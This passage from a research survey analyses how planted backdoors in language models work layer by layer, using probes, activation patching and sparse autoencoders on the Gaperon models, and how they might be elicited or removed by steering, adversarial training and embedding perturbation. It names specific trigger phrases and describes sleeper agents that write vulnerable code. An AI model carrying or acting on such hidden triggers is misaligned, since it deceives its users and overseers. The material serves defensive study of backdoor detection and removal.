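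The model does not necessarily compute this at 45% depth. Information persists in the residual stream, so a probe there may be reading something that a much earlier layer wrote or that attention copied from another position. Anthropic's probes use only activations from the last token of the prompt, which is the same in both versions. A low ratio in the early layers therefore means only that little of the difference has reached that token. The model could already be processing the year at other positions.

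The decline after the peak is ambiguous too. Suppose a layer pushes the two groups 6 units apart on some axis and later layers preserve that gap. With groups of equal size, the variance between them is 9. If prompts within each group vary with a standard deviation of 1, the ratio is 9. If later layers add unrelated information that raises the standard deviation to 3, the ratio falls to 1, although the signal is as strong as before.

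A probe also cannot tell whether the model uses what the probe reads. *Understanding AI from the Inside* gives the example of "leftover" information from earlier processing, which later layers may ignore. One test is to erase the probe's direction $w$ from the hidden state,

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w,$$

and see whether the behaviour changes. Anthropic's experiments only read the activations. In models with a different backdoor, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, found that many features which detect the trigger do little to control the behaviour. The opposite can happen as well, since Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, found a signal that drives the behaviour but escapes the obvious probe.

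Based on the probe results, a defender would perturb at around layer 14 of a 32-layer model. The trigger seems to cause a similar shift in many prompts at that layer, which is what a universal perturbation needs. The shift is also large compared with the ordinary variation between prompts, so a tight bound might keep the adversary from reaching it. The defender cannot use the ratio to choose $\epsilon$, because it does not give the length of the shift.

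A probe built from "dangerous" answers detects the trigger's shift very well, but this does not establish that an adversary pushing toward such answers would reproduce that shift. The best of 1,000 random directions separated the prompts almost as well, scoring 95.3%. When two groups are far apart, a direction only slightly aligned with the gap can separate them. Anthropic also suspects that its method of planting the backdoors may have made the signal unusually prominent.

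### Early detection and late effect

The early and late findings can both be true if early layers combine the trigger's tokens into a signal, the residual stream carries it through the middle layers, and later layers turn it into an answer. Ablating an early MLP would then stop the signal from forming. A probe in the middle layers could detect the signal at the last token, but a tuned lens would show nothing unusual until the answer began to form. Lasnier and colleagues also found that the trigger signal forms in early layers in models backdoored during pre-training.

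This reading is plausible, but none of these studies made all the measurements on the same fine-tuned model. The models differ in size, and the planted behaviours range from toxic sentences to insecure code. The GPT-2 ablations also found no single late module that was necessary for the backdoor, so if later layers produce the effect in GPT-2, several of them probably contribute.

If this reading is right, the best place to perturb is after most of the detection and before the signal becomes an answer, as in the earlier toy example with two detectors.

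The right layer to perturb may also change during training. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) describes a model poisoned through human feedback to respond to `CalatheaOrnata`, the trigger of the first contest model. Making a single attention head attend evenly to all tokens lowered the ASR most when the head was in layer 5 or layer 11. Zeng and colleagues' choice of layer 9 falls between the two. But after the defender planted a second, known backdoor as part of the defence, layer 7 became the most important, with layer 4 playing a smaller part. LAT changes the weights too, so the layer that was right before training may not stay right throughout.

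## A pre-trained backdoor traced layer by layer: Gaperon

Testing whether early detection and late effect belong to one mechanism requires several measurements on the same backdoored model. Researchers at Inria, the French computer science institute, have taken such measurements on Gaperon, a family of open French-English language models that contain harmless backdoors. Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) describe in *Gaperon* how they planted the backdoors during pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text.

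Each of the two triggers consists of three Latin words. "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat" makes the model continue an English text in French, and "Illustrium Solaris Perpetuum" makes it continue in German. For each trigger, Godey and colleagues prepared 25,600 passages that begin in English and switch language immediately after the trigger. They scattered these passages through trillions of tokens of training text, and the models saw each one only once. That was enough, as a test on 1,000 new English documents showed:

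| Model | Layers | ASR, French trigger | ASR, German trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 16 | 91.2% | 89.6% |
| 8B | 32 | 98.9% | 98.3% |
| 24B | 40 | 99.3% | 99.0% |

The 8B model has the same number of layers and the same vector size as Llama-2-7B, so its layer numbers are easy to compare with those in the removal experiments. A change of language is also easier to measure than insecure code or toxicity.

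### Activation patching

Activation patching means copying an activation from one run of a model into another to measure what it causes. It takes three runs:

1. Run the model on a prompt with the trigger and store its activations.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, in which noise or other words replace the trigger, so that the model continues in English.
3. Repeat the corrupted run, but overwrite one activation with the stored one.

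Papers on patching call the first run "clean", which is confusing here because it is the one with the trigger.

Kulumba and colleagues measure the effect with a logit difference, $LD$: the average score that the model gives to a set of French tokens as the next token, minus the average for a set of English ones. The recovery is the share of the trigger's effect that the copied activation brings back:

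$$\text{Recovery} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{triggered}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}} \times 100\%.$$

In the 8B model, the median $LD$ is about 5.5 with the French trigger and about −0.9 when noise replaces it. If copying one hidden state into the corrupted run raised $LD$ to 2.3, it would recover 3.2 of the 6.4-point gap, or 50%.

The copying can also go the other way, from the corrupted run into the triggered one, to see whether the French disappears. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that restoring an activation tests whether it is sufficient for the behaviour, while corrupting it tests whether it is necessary.

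They illustrate this with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a neuron responds to the combination. Corrupting either word breaks the circuit, but restoring only one does not repair it. Restoring the neuron's output does, because that output already reflects everything before it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns against the common mistake of calling a set of components "the" mechanism because patching it changes the output, since patching other components might have had the same effect.

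### Depth of formation in three model sizes

Lasnier and colleagues patched hidden states at each layer and token position in all three Gaperon models. They report that the trigger signal forms at 7.5–25% of the models' depth. In the 8B model, the signal settles at the last trigger token within about the first three or four layers (7.5–12.5% of depth). In the 24B model, it does so within the first four to seven layers (10–17.5%).

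The German trigger in the 1B model is an exception. Its signal first forms at a token in the middle of the trigger and reaches the last token only around layer 12 of 16. A defender who perturbed the last token's state a quarter of the way through the model would do so before the signal arrived there.

Lasnier and colleagues suggest that models may always recognise triggers in their first few layers, however many layers follow. Recognition might instead take a fixed share of the depth. The two larger models, with 32 and 40 layers, are too similar in depth to show which is right. In an 80-layer model, the signal would be complete after four to seven layers under the first hypothesis, and after eight to fourteen if recognition took the same share of the depth as in the 24B model.

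Each head in an attention block separately selects which earlier positions to read and what to copy from them. For each trigger, Lasnier and colleagues listed the ten heads whose activations did most to restore the effect and compared them with the ten that matter most when the model continues ordinary French or German text. The Jaccard index, which is the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on either, ranged from 0.18 to 0.43 across models and languages, so the lists shared three to six heads. Two random lists of ten from the 8B model's 1,024 heads would share 0.1 heads on average.

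In the 8B model, most of these heads are in the last third of the network, long after the signal has formed. This fits the idea that early layers detect the trigger and later ones produce its effect, partly using components that already control the model's output language. The evidence for this reuse is stronger for German than for French. When Lasnier and colleagues disabled the shared heads, the models got worse at predicting German text both with and without the trigger. For French, the 8B and 24B models hardly changed. The researchers suspect that the large amount of French in the training data gave these models other ways to produce the same output.

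### Three phases in the 8B model

Kulumba and colleagues traced the French trigger through the 8B model in more detail. They number the layers from 0 to 31, so layer 3 is the fourth layer after the input embeddings. The trigger is nine tokens long, three per word, and always comes at the end of the prompt. They describe the circuit in three phases.

**Composition** happens in layers 3–7, where attention heads gather information from the trigger's tokens into the last one. When Kulumba and colleagues restored only the last position's state in a corrupted run, recovery was near zero at layer 0 and rose most steeply around layers 4 and 5. As a control, they restored all nine positions and recovered about 100% of the effect from layer 0 onward. All the information is therefore present from the start, but spread over nine positions.

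Restoring the 128 heads in layers 3–6 one at a time never recovered more than about 3%, and the best ten heads together accounted for 20–25%. These figures may understate each head's contribution, because restoring one head has little effect if several have to act together. Heimersheim and Nanda make this point about circuits that work like AND gates and recommend corrupting heads instead.

The trigger depends on the order of tokens within each word much more than on the order of the words. When Kulumba and colleagues shuffled all nine tokens, the model preferred French on 12% of prompts, compared with 98% for the intact trigger. When they rearranged the three words instead, four of the five new orders still worked on at least 96% of prompts, and the fifth, a full reversal, worked on 70%. They infer that the heads first assemble each word from its tokens and then add the three words together,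 which would explain why word order has little effect.

**Propagation, layers 8–30.** The signal stays at the last position until the end of the network. Kulumba and colleagues trained a linear probe at each layer to tell French from English, using 30 pairs of sentences. The probes correctly classified ordinary French text at every layer, but in most of the middle and later layers they classified the triggered state as English, even though the model was about to write French. Corrupting that state removed the backdoor's effect, so the signal was present in a form the probes could not detect.

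They conclude that the signal is at right angles to the model's normal French–English direction, but their own measurements give this little support. They estimated that direction at each layer by subtracting the English state from the French one for each pair of sentences and averaging the results. At layers 16–29, where the trigger is best hidden, the differences for individual pairs point in inconsistent directions, so the average does not mean much. A classifier trained on ordinary French still misses the signal, and this is the result that matters to a defender who hopes to recognise trigger states by their resemblance to the final behaviour.

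This phase is not entirely passive either. Restoring the attention output of layer 17 recovered 22% of the effect on average, though with a standard deviation of 15 points across prompts. One of the two heads that Lasnier and colleagues found important for both triggers is also in layer 17. But when Kulumba and colleagues switched off that layer's attention, the trigger still mostly worked, and they say its role is unclear.

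**Readout, layer 31.** Restoring the output of the last MLP block recovered about 62% of the effect, more than any other single component. The probes also classify the state as French only at this layer. Like the neuron in the "Nobel Peace" example, this block receives the result of all earlier layers' computation, and copying its output copies that result too, so the 62% does not measure the block's own contribution. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, found a similar late effect at the last token when they traced how models recall facts, and called it unsurprising because the model reads its prediction from there.

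Restoring the last position at layer 3 recovers 1% of the effect if noise has replaced the trigger's embeddings, but 47% if common English words have. Part of the gap arises because recovery is measured from the corrupted baseline, which is lower with English words (median $LD$ of −2.4). Using median values, 1% recovery from the noise baseline means a patched $LD$ of about −0.84, which would count as 20% recovery from the English-word baseline. The other 27 points need another explanation. Kulumba and colleagues argue that the noise disrupts the heads in layers 4–7, which still have to read the other eight positions. When those positions hold ordinary words, the heads can carry the restored signal forward.

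Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, had already found that adding noise and swapping in similar words can point to different parts of a model. In one factual recall experiment, noise produced a clear peak around layer 16 that almost vanished with word swaps. They recommend swapping words because noise creates inputs unlike anything the model has seen. In Gaperon, noise made the 8B model write repeated characters or code fragments in six of ten sample outputs.

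The 47% is therefore the better estimate, and it places composition earlier in the network. Kulumba and colleagues say the curve is still steepest at layers 4 and 5 under both methods, but if nearly half of the effect is already at the last position by layer 3, the halfway point must be close to that layer. This agrees better with the three or four layers that Lasnier and colleagues found using fake triggers instead of noise.

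The three phases describe a single trigger, learned in pre-training, that causes a harmless change of language. Kulumba and colleagues' patching results for the German trigger were too noisy to trace it, probably because German made up less than 1% of the training text. They did not repeat the analysis on the other two model sizes, and they warn that backdoors from fine-tuning, or with other kinds of trigger, may work differently. Results from a second model family would have helped, but when Antoun and colleagues tried Apertus, another open family whose developers had planted a trigger for German, the trigger did not fire reliably. The training data contained only 50 poisoned conversations, each repeated twice, which may be why.

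### How much of the bottleneck is built in

Kulumba and colleagues ran the model on triggered prompts and replaced the last position's state, one layer at a time, with its corrupted counterpart. When the corruption used noise, this removed the entire effect at every layer. When it used English words, which they tried only at layers 5, 15 and 31, it removed about 95%. They conclude that the last position is a serial bottleneck, meaning that the whole circuit runs through it with no parallel route.

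If that held for backdoors in general, a defender could perturb a single token's state and ignore the rest of the prompt. But the design of the experiment guarantees part of the result. The model predicts the next token from the final position alone, so replacing that position's state after the last layer with its corrupted version gives exactly the corrupted scores. This is true of any behaviour in any model of this type, with or without a backdoor.

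The last position is also the trigger's last token, so corrupting it at layer 0 spoils the trigger, just as corrupting "Peace" spoils "Nobel Peace". The position is necessary at that layer, but it is not a bottleneck, because the model still needs information from the other eight tokens. The control that restored all nine positions shows this.

The most informative evidence comes from the middle layers. If the last position is corrupted at layer 15, the next sixteen layers could in principle read the trigger's tokens again and rebuild the signal, but they do not rebuild enough of it to matter. Restoring the last position after composition also brings back most of the effect, so its state there is necessary and largely sufficient. This is a substantial finding about the middle of the network, but it does not show that the entire circuit is a single-position pipeline.

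It also leaves open whether the other trigger positions still contribute. Kulumba and colleagues corrupted those positions only from layer 28 onward, where few layers remain that could use them, and found almost no effect. In a separate experiment, they blocked attention to the trigger's positions. Doing so only in the late layers changed nothing, but the trigger's effect weakened as they extended the block back to layer 17. So the middle layers may still use information from the trigger's tokens, even if they cannot rebuild the signal from those tokens alone.

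A stronger test would put ordinary text between the trigger and the point where the behaviour starts. The signal would then have to travel to a position outside the trigger, as it must in chat models, where formatting tokens come before the response. Gaperon is not well suited to this test because its training passages change language directly after the trigger, so the model has seen no examples of a delayed switch. The measurements also cover only the first token after the prompt. Once the model has written a few French words, those words make further French likely, and the trigger may no longer matter.

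### What a perturbation would have to imitate

Suppose a defender ends an English prompt with nine ordinary words of one token each, to give the adversary as many positions as the French trigger uses. Let $s^{l}_{j}$ be the difference that the real trigger would make to the state at the $j$-th of these positions after layer $l$. To cover the trigger state, the adversary must be able to add all nine differences at once:

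$$\sqrt{\lVert s^{l}_{1}\rVert^2 + \dots + \lVert s^{l}_{9}\rVert^2} \;\le\; \epsilon.$$

Before composition, all nine terms matter, so if each difference has length $r$, the adversary needs a bound of $3r$. It also has to find the right combination, and a partial match may help very little. When Kulumba and colleagues restored only the last position at layer 0, $LD$ stayed at about −1, the level of the corrupted prompt. A gradient search that starts from ordinary words may therefore have little gradient to follow, much as in the toy model with ReLU detectors. The search is somewhat easier because several arrangements of the three words would work. The advantage of perturbing at this depth is that training against a successful attack can weaken the composing heads themselves.

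An adversary that perturbs a layer where the signal is still being composed has to imitate a partial signal. Part of the signal is already at the last position, and the remaining heads will read the rest from the other eight. An adversary that changes only the last position is roughly in the situation of the layer-3 experiment with English words, because the defender's prompt has ordinary words elsewhere. Imitating the last position's state exactly at that layer would produce about half of the effect. The adversary could push further in the same direction to make up the difference, if the bound allows. An untargeted adversary that strongly perturbs every position could disrupt the heads that the backdoor depends on, as the noise did in that experiment.

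After composition, the adversary needs to imitate little more than the difference at the last position, which has length $R$. Leaving out the differences at the other eight positions means the perturbation does not strictly cover the trigger state, but the later layers seem to make little use of them. The defender may not need the nine extra words, since the adversary can add the vector to the last token of any prompt. This takes a smaller perturbation overall only if $R$ is smaller than $3r$. Neither Lasnier and colleagues nor Kulumba and colleagues report these lengths, and the difference at the last position could well be longer than any of the nine it came from.

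At this depth, a targeted adversary may find the wrong direction. It would search for a vector that makes the model write French, and the trigger's signal is only one such vector. Ordinary French context also produces states that lead to French, and the probes can tell those states apart from the trigger's. If the adversary finds a vector for ordinary French first, training may leave the trigger's mechanism intact, as with attacks that only suppress refusal. Even if the adversary finds the trigger's signal, training will mostly change how later layers respond to it and leave the heads that compose it unchanged. According to Kulumba and colleagues, the last MLP handles this signal and normal French alike, which makes it hard to disable one without harming the other. After that block, the state is close to that of any text about to continue in French, so a perturbation there would have almost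 nothing specific to the trigger to imitate.

A small perturbation is therefore most likely to reproduce this backdoor's signal after layer 7, counting from 0 (layer 8 if the input embeddings count as layer 0). This prediction is based on where the signal is, and such predictions have failed before. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, used patching to locate 652 facts in GPT-J, then edited its weights at different layers to change them. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in how well an edit worked, and where patching had located the fact explained only a further 0.1%. Adversarial training differs from editing a single fact, but this result is a good reason to test interventions at several depths before choosing one, as Antoun and colleagues did by adding and removing individual features in Gaperon.

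## Switching the Gaperon backdoor on and off at different layers

When Kulumba and colleagues patched the 8B model, they copied whole hidden states, so they could see where the trigger's signal was but not which part of the state carried it. Antoun and colleagues broke the same models' activations into smaller pieces, then removed some to turn the backdoor off and added others to turn it on. Adding a piece to a clean prompt's hidden state is close to what the adversary does in LAT, so their results give some idea of which layers an adversary could succeed at.

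### Sparse autoencoders and two tests

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to describe an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. It turns the activation $x$ into a long list of numbers $h_1, h_2, \dots$, nearly all of them 0, and then rebuilds $x$ as

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_j h_j d_j .$$

Each $d_j$ is a fixed direction, $b$ is a constant vector, and $h_j$ is the amount of direction $j$ in the activation. Researchers call each direction a feature and say that it fires when $h_j$ is above 0. Training rewards the autoencoder for rebuilding activations accurately with few features. Researchers hope that something rare and distinctive, such as a trigger, will get its own feature.

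Antoun and colleagues trained separate autoencoders on the output of the attention block, the output of the MLP block and the residual stream after the layer. For the 8B model, the dictionaries had 32,768 or 131,072 features, and the main autoencoders were trained with a target of only one or five active features per token. To find features related to a trigger, the researchers looked for those that fired at the trigger's last token but not on random training text or ordinary translation requests. The translation requests help to rule out features that respond to French in general. The researchers gave each feature an F1 score, which is 1 only if the feature fires on every trigger and on nothing else. They chose the ten highest-scoring features as candidates for two tests, each on 100 English prompts.

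The ablation experiment tests whether removing the candidate features turns the backdoor off. On prompts containing the trigger, the researchers replaced the activation with the autoencoder's reconstruction, leaving out the candidate features. They then compared how often the continuations were still in French with the rate under the full reconstruction. If the full reconstruction alone brought that rate below 50%, they discarded the test, because the autoencoder had already broken the backdoor.

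In the steering test the prompt has no trigger, and the researchers add one feature's direction to the activation:

$$x' = x + \alpha\, m_j\, d_j .$$

Here $m_j$ is an estimate of the feature's highest value on prompts without the trigger, and the strength $\alpha$ is 0.5, 1, 2 or 4. If the model now continues in French, that direction alone is sufficient to produce the behaviour.

### Detection without control

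The results are clearest at layer 15 (counting from 0) of the 8B model, with autoencoders trained on text in which about 1% of examples contained the triggers. Each figure is the best any autoencoder achieved, so figures in the same row can come from different autoencoders.

| Trigger | Activation | Best F1 | Steering: target language without trigger | Ablation: fall in target language with trigger |
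|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | Attention output | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points |
| French | MLP output | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points |
| French | Residual stream | 1.00 | 89% | 79 points |
| German | Attention output | 1.00 | 0% | 1 point |
| German | MLP output | 1.00 | 0% | 4 points |
| German | Residual stream | 1.00 | 0% | 92 points |

All three kinds of activation contain features that detect the trigger perfectly, but only the residual stream gives much control over the backdoor. This fits the circuit in the previous section, where the trigger's signal is already in the residual stream by layer 15. The attention and MLP outputs contain only what layer 15 adds, so removing their response to the trigger leaves the signal in the residual stream.

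The test shows only that the particular features found in the MLP output have little effect. An adversary might still succeed by perturbing the MLP output. The model adds that output directly to the residual stream, so an adversary free to choose any vector could reach the same hidden states from there.

The scale factor $m_j$ may also have disadvantaged the best detectors. A feature that fires only on the trigger stays at 0 on prompts without it, so the formula, taken literally, adds almost nothing, however large $\alpha$ is.

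The 89% result also depends on which autoencoder is used. Antoun and colleagues trained four on the residual stream at this layer, and the other three induced French on 1%, 4% and 1% of prompts. Suppression was more consistent. Ablation with the two autoencoders that passed the validity check cut triggered French by 79 and 61 points, and triggered German by 92 points in both cases.

In the autoencoder behind the 89% result, the same feature is the best detector of both the French and the German trigger. It therefore can't determine which language later layers write, so something else in the hidden state has to carry that information. In the 8B model, 13 of the 27 layers that Antoun and colleagues could compare had at least one strong detector shared by both triggers. They found none in the 1B model.

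### Results by depth

Antoun and colleagues also trained one residual-stream autoencoder for each layer from 1 to 31, with the same settings. Ablation worked well across much of the early and middle layers. French steering reached a peak of 54% at layer 22, and German steering never exceeded 1%.

The choice of dictionary can matter as much as the choice of layer. At layer 15, an autoencoder with the larger dictionary and one active feature reached only 4%, while a smaller dictionary reached 89%. The layer sweep used the same settings as the 4% autoencoder, so it does not show that layer 22 is a better place to perturb than layer 15.

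Layers 15 and 26 are easier to compare because both had the same kind of broad search. At layer 26, the best French steering fell to 28%, and ablation removed only 6 points of triggered French, but it still removed 73 points of triggered German.

At layer 31, after the last MLP block, neither test worked. The best French feature fired on 95% of triggers, but only 19% of its firings were on triggers, and it mostly promoted common French words. Steering with any of the three candidates produced French on at most 3% of prompts. Removing all three raised the rate slightly, from 71% to 77%. Yet a gradient-based estimate ranked two of them among the 20 most influential features on 92% of prompts. Antoun and colleagues conclude that the features reflect an output language that was already determined.

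The steering test covered only three directions at layer 31, at limited strengths. An optimised adversary could probably still make the model produce French by perturbing that layer, but only in the uninformative way that Jermyn warned about.

In the 1B model, which has 16 layers, the results depended strongly on the autoencoders' training data. The layer sweep again used autoencoders trained on trigger-enriched data. Ablation cut triggered French by at least 80 percentage points at layers 2 to 8, while steering induced French on 26% of prompts at layer 11 and no more than 4% at any other layer. Other autoencoders were trained on the ordinary training mixture, where about 0.02% of examples contained a trigger. With these autoencoders, steering at layer 8 induced French on 98% of prompts, but ablation there cut triggered French by only 5 points.

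German suppression in the 1B model was strongest in the late layers. It reached 68 points at layer 11 in the sweep and 86 points at layer 12 with the ordinary mixture. This fits the earlier patching result that the German signal reaches the last trigger token only around layer 12 in this model. Antoun and colleagues also tried the 24B model, but its autoencoders did not train reliably.

### Inducing French and German without knowing the trigger

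A real defender would not have text containing the trigger. To approximate this, Antoun and colleagues trained another set of autoencoders on text from which they had removed every trigger. These are the best results at layer 15 of the 8B model for the three kinds of training text:

| Triggers in the autoencoder's training text | French steering | French ablation | German steering | German ablation |
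|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | No valid test | 93% | No valid test |
| About 0.02% of examples | 95% | 38 points | 7% | 2 points |
| About 1% of examples | 89% | 79 points | 0% | 92 points |

French steering works about equally well in all three rows, while ablation works much better when the autoencoder's training data contains more triggers. The direction that induces French is therefore more likely to represent ordinary French, which any autoencoder trained on this mixture would learn, than the trigger's own signal, which should have been hard to find with an autoencoder trained without the trigger. Kulumba and colleagues' French–English probes mostly failed to detect the trigger's signal, which also suggests that it differs from the representation of ordinary French.

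In the German column, a single direction induced German on 93% of prompts. This casts doubt on one of Antoun and colleagues' explanations, that German is hard to induce because the models saw so little of it in training and that a single direction may not be enough. Perhaps the trigger-enriched autoencoders instead had so many trigger features that an ordinary German feature did not rank in the top ten. The scale factor could also be responsible, because every feature in a trigger-free dictionary comes from ordinary text and so is more likely to have a useful $m_j$.

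The ablation tests in the first row were invalid because rebuilding the activation had already cut triggered French to 16% and triggered German to 0%. These autoencoders had directions that could produce both languages, but they lost whatever the trigger uses to produce them. This is suggestive, but an autoencoder can also break a backdoor by rebuilding activations badly. Two of the trigger-enriched autoencoders at this layer reduced triggered French to 0% even though each had a perfect detector.

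At layer 26, autoencoder reconstruction preserved the backdoor well enough for a valid test. Removing features from the trigger-free autoencoders cut triggered French from 75% to 39% and triggered German from 92% to 39%. By that depth, part of the trigger's effect seems to depend on features that are also active on ordinary text.

The audit was only partly blind. The autoencoders' training data did not contain the trigger, but Antoun and colleagues used triggered prompts to choose which features to test. A defender without the trigger would have to choose them another way, for example by trying many features and checking whether the output changes language.

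A LAT adversary does not need such a list. It can search for any vector that makes the model continue an English prompt in French, and at layer 15 a direction for ordinary French does this very well. An adversary that found this direction would elicit French without reproducing the trigger state. The outer step would then teach the model to keep writing English despite the perturbation. This might weaken the backdoor, since the last MLP block handles both signals. But the ordinary training examples mixed into LAT would counteract this effect, because the model still has to write French when a user wants it. Antoun and colleagues did not train the model against these directions, so their results don't show whether the backdoor would weaken.

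### The same split in fine-tuned backdoors

A few months before the Gaperon study, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues ran similar tests in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026), using models they had backdoored by fine-tuning or by editing the weights directly. They compared each backdoored Qwen3-8B model with its clean original on the same triggered prompts to find the features that had changed most. They then subtracted a feature's direction to suppress the backdoor, or added the direction on clean prompts to induce it.

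Switching a backdoor off and switching it on often took different features. One backdoor makes the model give harmful advice when the prompt names a certain country. Subtracting one feature reduced this backdoor's attack success rate (ASR) by 81%, but adding that feature to clean prompts never produced the advice. Subtracting another feature reduced the ASR by 14%, while adding it to clean prompts produced the advice 78% of the time.

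Mahmoud and colleagues also used 50 yes-or-no questions that mention no trigger to build a direction modelled on Anthropic's sleeper-agent probe. Adding it produced the country backdoor's harmful advice on 99% of clean prompts, while subtracting it reduced the attack success rate by only 38%. For a backdoor that makes a model mislabel the sentiment of reviews, the figures were 100% and 4%. The sentiment result is weaker evidence because there are only two labels, and a strong push in many directions might flip one to the other. The country result is closer to the Gaperon finding, in that a general direction for bad behaviour brings out the planted behaviour without capturing much of what the trigger does.

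### Steering a sleeper agent

A participant in an AI safety course that ended in January 2025 posted a less encouraging result on LessWrong. The author trained Llama-3.1-8B to respond to a trigger by reasoning about it in a scratchpad and then writing vulnerable code. The author then tried to prevent this by steering with three vectors, which came from pairs of contrasting texts about code, sentiment and the trigger word. Each vector was applied at three strengths to 200 coding prompts with the trigger and 200 without.

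None of the vectors significantly reduced the bad behaviour on triggered prompts, and they seemed to increase it slightly on clean ones. The weakest setting did almost nothing, and the strongest made the model noticeably less coherent. With steering, the model sometimes wrote in its scratchpad that its goal was now to promote secure code, but in most cases the model kept to its planted behaviour.

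This was a small experiment in which the author tried few contrasting pairs and relied on a language model for scoring, which often misjudged code samples. The code and sentiment vectors had only a moderate effect even on the original model, where the author reversed them to check that they could make its code less secure. The results also come from a single sleeper agent and may not hold for others. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* describes replications in which whether training removed a backdoor depended on details such as the optimiser used to plant it.

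The author expected larger models to resist steering more. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, by McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues, offers slight support for this. When steered off task, Llama-3.3-70B recovered partway through its answer only 3.8% of the time, but smaller models did so less than 1% of the time.

Other methods that use directions to suppress backdoors have worked much better. The method in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* compares responses to triggered and ordinary prompts, finds the direction that separates them at each layer, and edits the weights of layers 12 to 34 so that their outputs have no component along it. This cut the average ASR from about 99% to 2% in Gemma-3-4B and 5% in Qwen3-4B. It also completely removed a backdoor that inserts a secret key into code, including a version with a sleeper-agent trigger. *Watch the Weights*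 (2025) reports that another method, WeightWatch, reduced the ASR to 0% in 9 of 13 models.

The NEEDLE method has two advantages over the LessWrong experiment. It takes its direction from the model's real triggered behaviour, though this requires knowing the trigger. It also removes however much of that direction the layers would have added, whereas a fixed steering vector subtracts the same amount from every prompt, however strong the trigger's signal is. The range of layers also matters. On one Gemma backdoor, editing layers 1 to 22 lowered the attack success rate to 0% instead of 3%, but the model lost 3.5% of its general capability instead of 0.2%.

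The LessWrong result is weak evidence about whether LAT would work on such a model, because its author was trying to stop bad behaviour on triggered prompts, whereas an LAT adversary has to cause it on clean ones. The experiments by Antoun and colleagues and by Mahmoud and colleagues show how much the ability to do one can differ from the ability to do the other.

### Beyond a single direction

Antoun and colleagues' steering test tries ten features at four strengths, so at most 40 vectors for each autoencoder, and it adds the same vector at every position it changes. An LAT adversary working on one of their 32-token prompts can add a different vector at each token, and each vector can combine directions. Gradient descent adjusts all 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 numbers to make the bad answer more likely.

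A failed steering test therefore does not show that an adversary would fail at the same layer. At layer 15, for example, one set of features induced German on 0% of prompts and another on 93%. A success is more informative, because the adversary could add the same vector if the bound allowed. The steering strengths are multiples of $m_j$, which varies between features, so they do not translate directly into a value of $\epsilon$. Timing may also matter, because Antoun and colleagues intervene while the model is writing, but in Sheshadri and colleagues' version of LAT the adversary can change only the prompt's positions.

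Qin, Hua and colleagues tested something closer to the LAT adversary. Working with Llama-3.1-8B, they knew a backdoor's bad answer but not its trigger, and searched for a vector $\delta$ that would produce the answer on ordinary prompts:

$$\min_{\delta} \; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathcal{L}\big(x_i, \delta, \tilde{y}_i\big) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\delta\rVert^2 .$$

The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is low when the model gives the bad answer $\tilde{y}_i$ to prompt $x_i$ with $\delta$ added to the user's tokens. Here $\delta$ is a targeted universal perturbation, with a penalty on its length instead of a fixed bound.

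In a toy model that refuses any request about fruit, the trained vectors resembled autoencoder features for fruit, so the search had recovered something like the trigger. It failed to do this in a more realistic model, which Qin and colleagues had fine-tuned on false reports that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas. The four vectors they trained pushed the model to warn people about bananas, but none of the vectors' top features concerned peanuts. The researchers also got an unmodified model to answer "Phobos and Deimos" when asked to name two moons, but none of the top features concerned Mars. The trigger concept might have been present in a form that these features could not show, but these look like more cases where vectors elicit a behavior without covering its trigger.

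The position of the perturbation may explain part of the difference. Qin and colleagues fine-tuned only the second half of the layers in the toy models and looked for vectors in earlier layers. The backdoor's detector therefore had to come after the perturbation, so adding the idea of fruit was a natural way to activate it. In the banana model, however, they fine-tuned all the layers. They also warn that the toy models were easy cases because the fixed answers were related to the triggers.

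They had less success when they specified no bad answer and searched only for vectors that greatly changed a later layer's activations. Those vectors sometimes triggered the fruit backdoor, but not consistently across prompts. The method comes from Mack and Turner's 2024 post *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, which describes finding backdoors in the much smaller Qwen-1.8B from a single clean arithmetic prompt. An untargeted LAT adversary also searches without a specified bad answer.

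## Removing backdoors by perturbing input embeddings: PromptFix, SANDE and CROW

Researchers have found trigger detectors at different depths in different models, and a defender who has just downloaded a model may not know which layers contain them. Perturbing the input embeddings removes the need to know. The embeddings (layer 0) come before every other layer, so whichever layers detect the trigger will process the perturbation, and if the attack succeeds, the error signal can reach all of them.

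A trigger in the text is itself a change to the input embeddings, so an adversary that can change the right positions by enough can reproduce the trigger's embeddings, however the backdoor works in later layers. The perturbation also spreads through the model as a trigger would, because the model's own layers compute all the later states. The answer's tokens therefore never attend to the mixture of clean and perturbed states that perturbing a later layer creates. The perturbed embeddings may not match any real words, but the later states computed from them are consistent with one another.

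The drawback is that the adversary has to get past the detectors, as in the toy model, and may have to change several tokens correctly at the same time, as with Gaperon's French trigger.

### Soft tokens in place of a trigger

A soft token is a learned vector used in place of a word's embedding. Soft tokens give the adversary the extra positions that a trigger would occupy.

Zhang, Xi and colleagues (2024), in *PromptFix*, use two sets of them on text classifiers. The trigger tokens $t$ try to push every text into the attacker's class $y'$, and the fixing prompt $p$ tries to prevent this:

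$$\min_{p}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\, w\,\mathcal{L}\big(f(p\oplus x),\, y\big) \;-\; \min_{t}\, \mathcal{L}\big(f(p\oplus t\oplus x),\, y'\big)\Big].$$

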